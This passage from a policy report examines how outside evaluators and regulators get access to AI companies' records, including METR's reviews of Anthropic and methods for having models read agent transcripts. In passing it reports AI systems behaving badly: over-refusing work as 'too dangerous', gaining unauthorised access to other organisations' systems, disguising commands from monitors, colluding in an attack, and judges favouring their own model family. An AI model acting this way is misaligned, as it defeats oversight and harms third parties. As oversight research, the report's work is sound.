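The first of these is the most important. It applies to anyone who runs a network, including every company that offers an AI service, and requires them to record how the network is operating and any security incidents. It doesn't require logs to contain prompts, answers or a chain of thought. The measures on generative AI even limit record-keeping in one respect, by forbidding companies to keep identifiable user inputs unlawfully.

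In China, the provisions on recommendation algorithms allow inspections by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and by the telecoms, police and market authorities. Companies must give them technical help and data. Under the generative AI measures, the authorities can also make a company explain its training data and how its algorithms work. A 2018 police regulation let officers enter a company's offices and machine rooms, check that it was keeping logs, and copy what they needed.

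A Chinese official can enter the premises and take records that an American testing official can only request. But the Chinese official may find less than expected, because the rules grew out of the control of online speech, where the usual question is who posted something. A time, an account and a network address are often enough to identify the poster, but they don't explain why an agent gave itself administrator rights.

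The measures on generative AI also exclude companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. They would not cover a hacking test on an unreleased model, and Europe's AI Act may not either. The Cybersecurity Law would still require network logs from the company's servers. But when someone in Germany runs an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, neither its developer, Z.ai, nor the Chinese government gets a log.

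China's guidance goes further than its binding rules. In September 2025, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. It discusses risks such as loss of control and recommends that developers make AI systems traceable, but companies are not legally required to follow it. The committee's standard on the security of generative AI services is also formally voluntary, but officials use it when they decide whether to let a chatbot launch.

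The rules for AI agents are new everywhere. Bengio and colleagues, whose contributors include people at Alibaba, Huawei and a Chinese government research academy, wrote that governance mechanisms for agents "are only just beginning to emerge". They made auditability one of ten principles for managing agents.

### Who can insist, and who can read?

China's government has the broadest power to compel disclosure, but its regulator is the least independent of the three countries'. The Cyberspace Administration is also an office of the Communist Party, so it is unlikely to publish a finding that embarrasses the government. It is under less pressure from industry, because a company that wants to launch a chatbot in China can't withdraw the regulator's access.

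Judging by published work, Britain's institute has the most skilled readers of the three governments, and it has got developers to make changes. It also has the most to lose by antagonising them. In the United States, the FTC can force a company to hand over transcripts, but its lawyers mostly deal with advertising, privacy and fraud. CAISI employs people who know how to test a model, but it has no legal right to see developers' records.

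The obvious remedy would be for the FTC to have CAISI's staff read what the FTC obtains, under the confidentiality rules that protect such material. NIST's list of the bodies it expects the centre to work with includes the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, but not the FTC.

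## On what terms do independent evaluators work inside AI companies?

Independent evaluators, like the staff of CAISI, depend on companies to grant them access voluntarily. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to show evaluators much more than before, and the main dispute became how much of it the evaluators could publish.

### METR's review of Anthropic's safety case

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One section of the August 2026 edition, *Risk Report* (2026), covers misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The first of the section's eight numbered claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed. The sixth is that if such misalignment did exist, Anthropic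 would be "somewhat likely" to keep it from causing a catastrophe.

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so all their evidence about the models' behaviour came from Anthropic's own account.

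Their best guess was that the overall risk was low as of July, as Anthropic had said. But they thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

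If they are right, most of the argument rests on the first claim, which gets weaker every time Anthropic trains a more capable model. Once that claim fails, and if nobody can confidently rule out hidden misalignment, only the sixth claim remains, and its "somewhat likely" offers little to rely on in a catastrophe.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who had read only the public report would have had no way of knowing that they trusted the monitoring too much.

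A METR staff member spent three weeks in the spring attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of its own work. A METR employee and a Redwood employee later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring, with a similar result.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or cut any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after feedback from Anthropic, mostly to wording, and kept its conclusions. This is to Anthropic's credit, since the review is not flattering. But even when a company does not use its veto, readers cannot be sure that they are seeing all the reviews rather than only those the company allowed.

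### Has Anthropic changed anything?

Anthropic has revised its reports while METR was reviewing them. It gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and later a revised version. METR (2026) reviewed both and expected the public report to reflect the revision. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from models that automate AI research. METR again expected Anthropic to update the public text, and wrote a second review to cover the changes.

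These were changes to an argument. A better-argued report is useful, but it can describe exactly the same safeguards.

Preparing records for METR led Anthropic to an incident it had missed. In July, the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests, and reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while putting together material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

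Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. Using Claude to look for misconduct by Claude has the weakness that METR and Redwood ran into with GPT-5.6 Sol, but no team of people could have read 9.2 million transcripts. The fourth incident turned up before METR had read anything, because somebody at Anthropic had to make sure the set was complete before handing it over.

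### What the companies offered in September

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every leading AI company to give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He said Anthropic would do so whether or not the others did. The evaluators would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training that produces them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage from the essay in which Amodei names METR as an example of such evaluators.

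Access to training would be the biggest change. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not check OpenAI's account of how training had shaped its research model, but embedded evaluators with the access Amodei described could have examined the training.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that sets five conditions for making such arrangements credible. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks.

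| Subject | What the signatories want |
|---|---|
| Independence | Evaluators have full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and don't make payment depend on the findings |
| Range of views | Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree |
| Openness | Evaluators can speak promptly and unfiltered to the company's board, and can publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process |
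| Retaliation | Evaluators have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will continue if their findings are unwelcome |
| Access | Evaluators can use the same systems, data and tools as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff one to one |

Contact with the board matters most when an evaluator finds something urgent. Without it, an evaluator who thinks a model is too dangerous to release would have to tell the managers who want to release it, then wait for the redaction process to finish before telling anyone else.

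The signatories allow redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. A company could classify most of what it wants to hide as "intellectual property", so how much is redacted depends largely on who decides what the term covers.

### The dispute over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026). Anthropic's Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence".

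The companies worried that reports would reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff would take what they learned to a rival. These worries are reasonable, because METR works with several competing developers and people often move between evaluators and AI companies. Evaluators are also targets for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier in the year and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

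One safeguard under discussion was to have company employees watch the embedded teams at work. This would make leaks harder but also discourage staff from speaking frankly to evaluators, which is why the Forum asks for one-to-one conversations in its letter. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at a competitor at the same time. This seems sensible for individuals, and many professional firms do something like it, but applying it to whole organisations would force METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

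A trade secret can also be evidence of danger. A person who knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Three weeks later, a METR report showed how extensive the redactions could be.

### Six people at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a six-person METR team employee-like access. The team received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not veto the publication of the team's conclusions but could require some redactions.

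According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to account publicly for its decisions, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its training and computing power. Evaluators therefore see the information and give the public their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Its criteria say evaluators should not hold Anthropic's shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could meet this standard, as it is far too large to depend on Anthropic. The Forum's letter, however, rules out evaluators that do other significant business with the company they evaluate. Accenture could fail that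 test, because in December 2025 it and Anthropic set up a joint business group to sell Claude-based services to Accenture's clients.

On 5 November, METR published its first results under high access, on how much Anthropic's own AI is speeding up the company's research. This matters for safety because a developer whose models help build their successors could move faster than its safety checks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR was able to disagree publicly on this important point even though Anthropic had a right to redact.

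In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

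Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". There is a safety argument for this, because evidence about what speeds up AI research can also help developers speed it up, and people who worry about the pace of AI shouldn't want every developer to have it. But a company that cared only about beating its rivals would make the same redactions and could give the same reason.

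The terms of METR's work varied a good deal over the year, as three of its assessments show.

| METR's work in 2026 | Evidence | Company's rights over the text | What companies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot study of four developers, published in May | Internal models and raw chains of thought | Redaction | Nothing more that mattered to the conclusions, apart from cuts noted in the report |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal report | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
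| Assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, November | A private report and extensive other non-public data | Redaction | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which documented 44 incidents, sets out the terms of the pilot. Raw chain of thought is sensitive, yet the report lost little of importance. This suggests that a study's subject matters at least as much as its depth of access. A study of agent misbehaviour may embarrass a company, but one on the pace of its research could help its competitors.

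### Is a trusted verdict enough?

Six weeks before the November report, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had argued against relying on evaluators' verdicts. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which gives her own views and not METR's, describes the science of measuring whether humans might lose control of AI as "to put it generously, nascent". Accountants can check a company's books against settled rules and would probably reach the same verdict, but there are no settled rules for deciding whether a model would try to undermine its developer. Cotra thinks researchers can't develop such rules if they have to rely on opaque judgements.

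The November assessment supports her argument. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Another expert might therefore draw a different conclusion from the same evidence, but no other expert outside Anthropic can examine it without Anthropic's permission. The Forum's idea of embedding several organisations and letting them publish their disagreements would help, at least by showing readers how much a conclusion depends on who examined the evidence.

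Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is more optimistic about checking what companies say. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to prove them right or wrong, then report publicly. Apollo concedes that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

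Cotra objects that companies don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's eight numbered claims are structured, which is part of what Apollo wants. But it is hard to see what evidence would disprove a claim that something is "somewhat unlikely". Apollo's scheme needs claims more like "our monitoring catches nine in ten attempts to disable it", which an evaluator could test in a few weeks.

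### OpenAI's agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors for what it called a first phase of embedded assessments. The assessors included METR, Apollo and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and the investigations, and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. But he concluded that the agreements did not provide the employee-level access that Altman had promised in September.

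OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord that companies signed at the White House that month, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plausibly do fulfil the accord. He reads the omission as a sign that OpenAI may be retreating from Altman's pledge, though he hopes the first phase will lead to something closer to it.

METR now has agreements with both companies, so any ban on working for competitors can't apply to whole organisations. The two sets of agreements also show how broad the term "embedded evaluator" is. One company can use it for six people with staff-like access and another for a set of narrower projects, and both can say they have kept a commitment.

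### Grading the audits

A common scale would make such differences easier to see. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who runs the non-profit AVERI, proposed one with colleagues in *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026. Their scale's four "AI Assurance Levels" indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

At the first level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time, with some non-public information, and must trust much of what the company tells them. At the second, they get much more non-public information and examine how the whole company manages its risks, so they rely less on what it tells them. The third and fourth levels are meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors, which requires continuing access and some way to confirm that the records are genuine and complete. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting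 point for advanced developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. The third and fourth levels still need research.

By this measure, METR's October review was at most a first-level audit, because it relied on a report that Anthropic wrote. The embedded team is probably closer to the second level, and neither is close to the third. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its practices would not be robust against a developer trying to game the review.

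The gap between the second and third levels matters even if every company is honest. Anthropic didn't mean to leave out the transcripts that contained the fourth incident, and OpenAI's first search on behalf of METR and Redwood missed most of the relevant activity. An auditor who can confirm that records are complete will catch an honest mistake as well as a lie.

Brundage and colleagues also propose safeguards for auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms, so that a company couldn't shop around for the most accommodating contract. People who move between auditors and the companies they audit would go through cooling-off periods. The paper suggests looking for ways to pay auditors that don't make them depend on the company.

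### Can an evaluator be independent of a company that can send it home?

Gyges thinks METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

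Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. An important difference is that a bank can't choose its supervisor or ask them to leave.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) traces how people and money move between evaluators, AI companies and charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of AI safety research. One example is Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser who then worked for a charitable funder and now runs Guidelight, which belongs to the Forum. A career like that does not prove anything about a particular finding. Most people who understand how AI companies work have worked for one, and excluding them all would leave evaluators who know much less.

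Rules about conflicts of interest are therefore more useful than a ban. The Forum has some in its AEF-1 standard. But in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator whose sister runs the company he is evaluating and, halfway through, offers him a job at four times his salary. The Forum could fix this fairly easily by requiring evaluators to disclose such offers and by adding a cooling-off period.

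It can't remove the influence that the prospect of future access has on evaluators, a problem Bak-Coleman also raises. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted to a similar influence in their footnote.

Yet METR showed some independence from Anthropic in the autumn. It called the company's report far from adequate while Anthropic held a veto, and it questioned whether the company had missed its own warning threshold. But both times METR agreed that the overall risk was low, so neither finding gave Anthropic a strong reason to stop a release. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR concluded that a nearly finished model was too dangerous, perhaps shortly before the company went public.

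Outside funding only partly reduces evaluators' dependence on AI companies. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, and it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Losing Anthropic's goodwill would therefore threaten its finances less than those of a firm that relies on audit fees. But the companies still give METR access and free use of their models, and donors can't replace that access. Bak-Coleman adds that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

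Having a third party appoint evaluators deals more directly with their dependence on a company's goodwill. A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo and colleagues, provides good evidence for this approach from another field. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the assignment alone. Measuring pollution is also much simpler than judging a model's intentions. Still, there is no obvious reason why the pressure to please a client would be weaker in AI.

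A third party can appoint an evaluator only if the company has to give the evaluator access, which probably requires a law. The EU has the beginnings of such a law, under which the Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model. The EU's Code of Practice also expects signatories to use outside evaluators for their most advanced models, with some exceptions, but the companies choose the evaluators.

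A company may be more guarded when the law compels it to cooperate, as OpenAI seems to have been with California's subpoena. If it must admit an evaluator it didn't choose, it may have its lawyers sit in on every conversation. The best arrangement may be a legal minimum of access that the company can't withdraw, with further access given voluntarily. The minimum would have to include the evaluator's right to stay until it has finished and to tell a regulator what the company won't let it publish.

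Whoever appointed the evaluators would also need qualified people to choose from. METR now works inside Anthropic, has an agreement with OpenAI, is a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. A regulator that wanted a second opinion on METR's work would struggle to find a qualified person who had not already worked with METR or the company under evaluation.

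## How much access and computing power does a reader need?

Reading all the Hugging Face transcripts would take one person about 65 working years. The estimate is rough because OpenAI cut details of the transcripts' length from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say only that most were very long, often many millions of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes, usually a word or part of one).

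| Step | Figure used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | 1,300 transcripts of 2 million tokens each | 2.6 billion tokens |
| Words | Three-quarters of a word per token | About 2 billion words |
| Reading time | 250 words a minute | About 130,000 hours |
| Working years | 2,000 hours a year | About 65 years |

The number of transcripts comes from the investigation, but the other figures are assumptions. The reading speed of 250 words a minute is generous, since it suits a novel better than computer code. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of coding tasks that should take an engineer about an hour each. People need about two hours to review an agent's attempt at one and mark its errors. Even with 80 people, the European AI Office's safety unit would need about ten months to read the transcripts once.

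A model can process the same text in minutes. OpenAI first let the investigators process 40 million tokens a minute and had raised the limit to 400 million by their third visit. At that rate, 2.6 billion tokens would in theory take six and a half minutes. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore have a model read the records, but somebody still has to check its findings.

### How a model reads transcripts

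Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. The team includes staff from Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI and METR. Their worked example uses 1,247 transcripts from hacking exercises on which models had done surprisingly badly.

The researchers began by reading a few transcripts themselves and noticed that some models had declined steps as "too dangerous". They found a few more cases by searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry". The search was quick, but it missed refusals that used different words. So they wrote instructions for a model to read each transcript in full and put it in one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. They first tried this on ten transcripts and found that the model sometimes carried on with the hacking exercise instead of grading the transcript.

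People then label a sample and compare their labels with the model's before drawing conclusions from the full set. The sample has to include transcripts that the model marked as clean, or nobody will find out what it misses. Dubois and colleagues also recommend making the model quote the relevant passage, because models sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript.

The method can change how a test result is interpreted. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 audit in which researchers at the British institute examined 6,390 transcripts. One model had refused roughly 30% of its tasks, so its score was a poor guide to its ability.

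METR and Redwood worked in a similar way at OpenAI. For each search, GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections, listed the entries that showed a particular behaviour, and rated each from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest. The results depend heavily on how the search is worded. An early search for deception missed agents that had disguised their commands in their own transcripts. The investigators noticed some examples in follow-up work, then searched for tampering and found at least 96 cases.

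Random sampling takes fewer resources and works well for common behaviour. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a person who catches only 80% of problems can still rule out a problem rate of 5% or more by checking about 75 random transcripts and finding none. By the same arithmetic, ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,700 transcripts, nearly three times as many as the investigators had. The calculation also assumes that the transcripts are independent, which is a bad assumption for agents that share a message board.

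### How often the models are wrong

Mohl and colleagues measured the errors two AI readers, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, made when looking for four kinds of flaw in tests of AI agents. People checked 742 of the results. The table gives the share of real flaws each reader caught, then the share of clean transcripts it wrongly flagged.

| Flaw in the test | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Flagged by either |
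|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could see the answer | 70% / 16% | 42% / 5% | 75% / 20% |
| The required format was unclear | 25% / 3% | 45% / 11% | 61% / 13% |
| The agent could guess the answer | 93% / 14% | 44% / 6% | 93% / 17% |
| A tool was broken | 74% / 11% | 17% / 8% | 78% / 17% |

Real flaws were rare, so these figures are uncertain. GPT-5.4's true rate for broken tools could be anywhere from 42% to 100%. The people checking could also see the models' verdicts, which probably made the models look better, so Dubois and colleagues advise hiding the verdicts.

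False alarms take a lot of time to check. Suppose that 65 of 1,300 transcripts contain some misconduct, and that a model reads them as well as GPT-5.4 did in the first row of the table. It would catch about 45 of the 65 and wrongly flag about 200 others, so about four in five flags would be false. Pisupati and colleagues found that people took 20 to 30 minutes to check the flags on one short run. At that speed, one person would need two or three weeks to check the 245 transcripts flagged in a single search, and the investigators at OpenAI ran twelve searches.

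Pisupati and colleagues had experts check open-weight models' criticisms of agents' work. The best model pointed to a real error about 88% of the time but explained it correctly only about 65% of the time. An investigator can use its criticisms to decide where to look, but shouldn't copy its explanation into a report. The experts reviewed only what the models had flagged, so these figures don't show how many errors the models missed.

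Models seem to do best when the evidence is in one place. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three models with human graders on 200 samples of coding agents' work. The models agreed well with people on simple matters, such as which files an agent had read. They struggled to judge whether an agent had followed its instructions, because this meant tracking everything it did through a long log. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 recorded far fewer safety problems than human raters did. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. But when hundreds of agents plan an attack over several days, the evidence is extremely scattered.

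A model may also detect a problem but have no way to report it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their company's own food-ordering agent. In one batch of 100 conversations, people found 23 defects, but the automatic check did not fail any conversation. Yet the model that scored the conversations had often flagged problems, writing 125 notes about suspected bugs across 220 conversations. The scoring form had no suitable category for most of these notes, and they had no effect on whether a conversation passed. This is one small company's experience, but others could avoid this problem with little effort by deciding who receives the notes before the model starts reading.

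Government testers use AI readers too. CAISI used them to search for cheating because its staff could not read every transcript. UK AISI tests its AI reader against cheating that people found by hand, but still treats the reader's counts as minimums, which is a sensible rule for anyone who publishes such numbers.

### Should a model read transcripts of its own kind?

Some models grade other models from their own family more leniently. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models graded customer-service conversations, and each favoured its own family most. *GAUGE* (2026) measured the effect by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5 as judges. The Claude judge gave other Claude models an extra 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, though this hardly changed the ranking. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, models were modestly less likely to rate an answer unacceptable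 if it came from their own family.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own work, nine marked it down and three showed no measurable bias either way. An investigator would therefore have to measure the bias for the particular model and kind of transcript.

These experiments tested how models mark answers, and we can infer little from a small bias in marking about whether a model would cover for another one. The investigators at OpenAI had a more serious worry. GPT-5.6 Sol had joined in the attack, and reading about agents that worked together against the rules might make it more inclined to do the same.

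The obvious precaution is to add a model from another company as a second reader. In Mohl and colleagues' results, accepting flags from either of two models caught at least as many flaws as using one model, but raised more false alarms. OpenAI is unlikely to send its models' raw reasoning to Anthropic's or Google's servers, but it could run an open-weight model on its own computers. That model would probably be a weaker reader, but it would be less likely to share Sol's blind spots.

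### Kinds of access

Auditors can ask to examine a model itself as well as its records, and debates about audits mostly concern how much of the model they should see.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Replies to the auditor's own prompts | Will the model explain how to make a weapon? |
| Word probabilities | How likely the model considered each next word | How close did it come to answering differently? |
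| Internal activations | The numbers inside the model as it processes text | Does it process a lie differently from the truth? |
| Weights | The trained model itself, to run or alter | Can someone remove its safeguards by retraining it? |
| Training data | What the model learned from | Did training reward cheating? |
| Documents | Safety plans, test results and staff reports | Did the company know about a problem? |

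An auditor can have one kind of access without another. The investigators at OpenAI had raw chains of thought, which most auditors never see, but could not send prompts to the main model. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed grade how much confidence an audit deserves, rather than the auditor's access.

Deeper access can decide whether an audit succeeds. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which teams looked for a model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only send prompts did not. Internal access may also become more important because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what models do, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

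### What each resource buys

Companies resist giving auditors access because they want to protect their trade secrets, so Goyal and colleagues asked whether more data or computing power could make up for less access. The auditor in their experiments is a "probe", a small neural network trained to do one audit task. They trained probes with many combinations of access, data and computing power, running each combination 64 times.

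| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How differently does a model treat two groups, on average? | Did the developer report the model's real answer, or its answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Access | Prediction, then raw score, then internal layers | The same | Reply text, then word probabilities, then internal layers |
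| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Computing power (numbers the probe can adjust) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Data and computing power | Access | Access to one internal layer |

For fairness, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With the larger probes, more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because an auditor who collects enough of the model's outputs can estimate the gap from those alone.

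The results differed for manipulation, where a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to another, similar input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the prediction scored about 0.5 however much data or computing power it had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the internal layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. A developer can easily swap a final answer, but faking every step that led to it is much harder. More queries also helped, up to about 100 per model.

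The lie-detection task used real language models, instructed either to be truthful or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly.

Access to the layer nearest the output raised the probes' score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes with access to that one layer scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000, while probes with no internal access scored 0.90 with 3,000. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had 3,000 transcripts.

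The access an auditor needs also depends on the model. Probes using the reply text alone scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral. A rule based on tests of Gemma would give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

The detectors did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind of lie, a model denied knowing an answer after the user had said they meant harm. Extra data usually made results on new lies slightly worse, and extra access did the same for some lies, perhaps because the probes had learned peculiarities of the lies in their training data. A company that shows a regulator a lie detector with a score of 0.99 should have to say which lies it was tested on.

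These results suggest that if a company won't open its model to a fairness audit, the auditor could accept more queries instead and might lose very little. An auditor who suspects the company of faking answers shouldn't accept that trade. The fairness and manipulation tasks used tiny models with five inputs and invented data, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a product like ChatGPT.

### Why the study can't settle how many records to ask for

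Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to logs, though they suggest that future studies could add deployment logs. All three tasks test how a model responds to queries. Someone investigating an incident wants to know what particular agents did on particular days, and sending new queries to GPT-5.6 Sol would not recover the messages its agents left in July.

The lie-detection task did use transcripts, but each was a single question and reply, with a label showing whether the reply was a lie. Transcripts from an incident are long and have no such labels. In the study, "computing power" means the size of a probe that would fit easily on a laptop, so it has little to do with the 400 million tokens a minute that the investigators used at OpenAI.

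A regulator therefore can't learn from the study whether 285 transcripts are enough, whether tool calls are useful without the reasoning, or how long a company should keep either. Researchers could test this with the same approach by taking an incident with nearly complete records, giving teams different portions of them, and seeing which teams reconstruct it correctly. Something similar happened by accident at OpenAI, where the investigators' set of transcripts grew between visits.

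### Reading records without taking copies

OpenAI kept the Hugging Face transcripts on its premises, and the investigators read them there. This protected the company's secrets while letting outsiders read raw reasoning. But it caused trouble when the investigators wrote their report, because they did much of the writing elsewhere.

The investigators describe one agent that other agents pressed to sacrifice its own chance of success for an experiment. The report doesn't establish whether the agent did so, because the investigators added the story after leaving and the AI-written analysis didn't make this clear. They also saw many examples of another behaviour but didn't collect them before leaving, and they no longer remember some of their early searches. OpenAI could have avoided most of these problems by keeping the investigators' workspace open, with a history of every search, until the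 report came out.

The company's staff can also run the analysis and share the result. The file store that held the agents' message board had about 20 million entries, and the investigators received only the 1.2 million that began with the letters agents used to mark messages. They examined the other 18.8 million with the help of an OpenAI researcher and concluded that these did not look like deliberate communication. This avoided a large data transfer, but it works only if outsiders can trust the person running the search or check their work.

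A secure enclave reduces the need for that trust. It is a sealed part of a computer, designed so that the machine's owner cannot read its memory. The company would load encrypted transcripts, the investigators would load their own search program, and the hardware would confirm that this exact program was running. The enclave would output only results that both sides had agreed to release. The investigators would not get copies of the transcripts, and the company would not see what they were searching for.

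Enclaves are better suited to counting than to judging individual passages. An enclave could report that 700 agents had joined an attack without revealing what they wrote. But an investigator checking whether a passage was wrongly flagged has to read it, so some text must leave the enclave or appear on a screen in a supervised room. An enclave also can't show that the company loaded every relevant transcript. The investigators at OpenAI could spot the gap in their transcripts only because they could compare them with the agents' messages.

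## Who may read people's conversations with AI systems?

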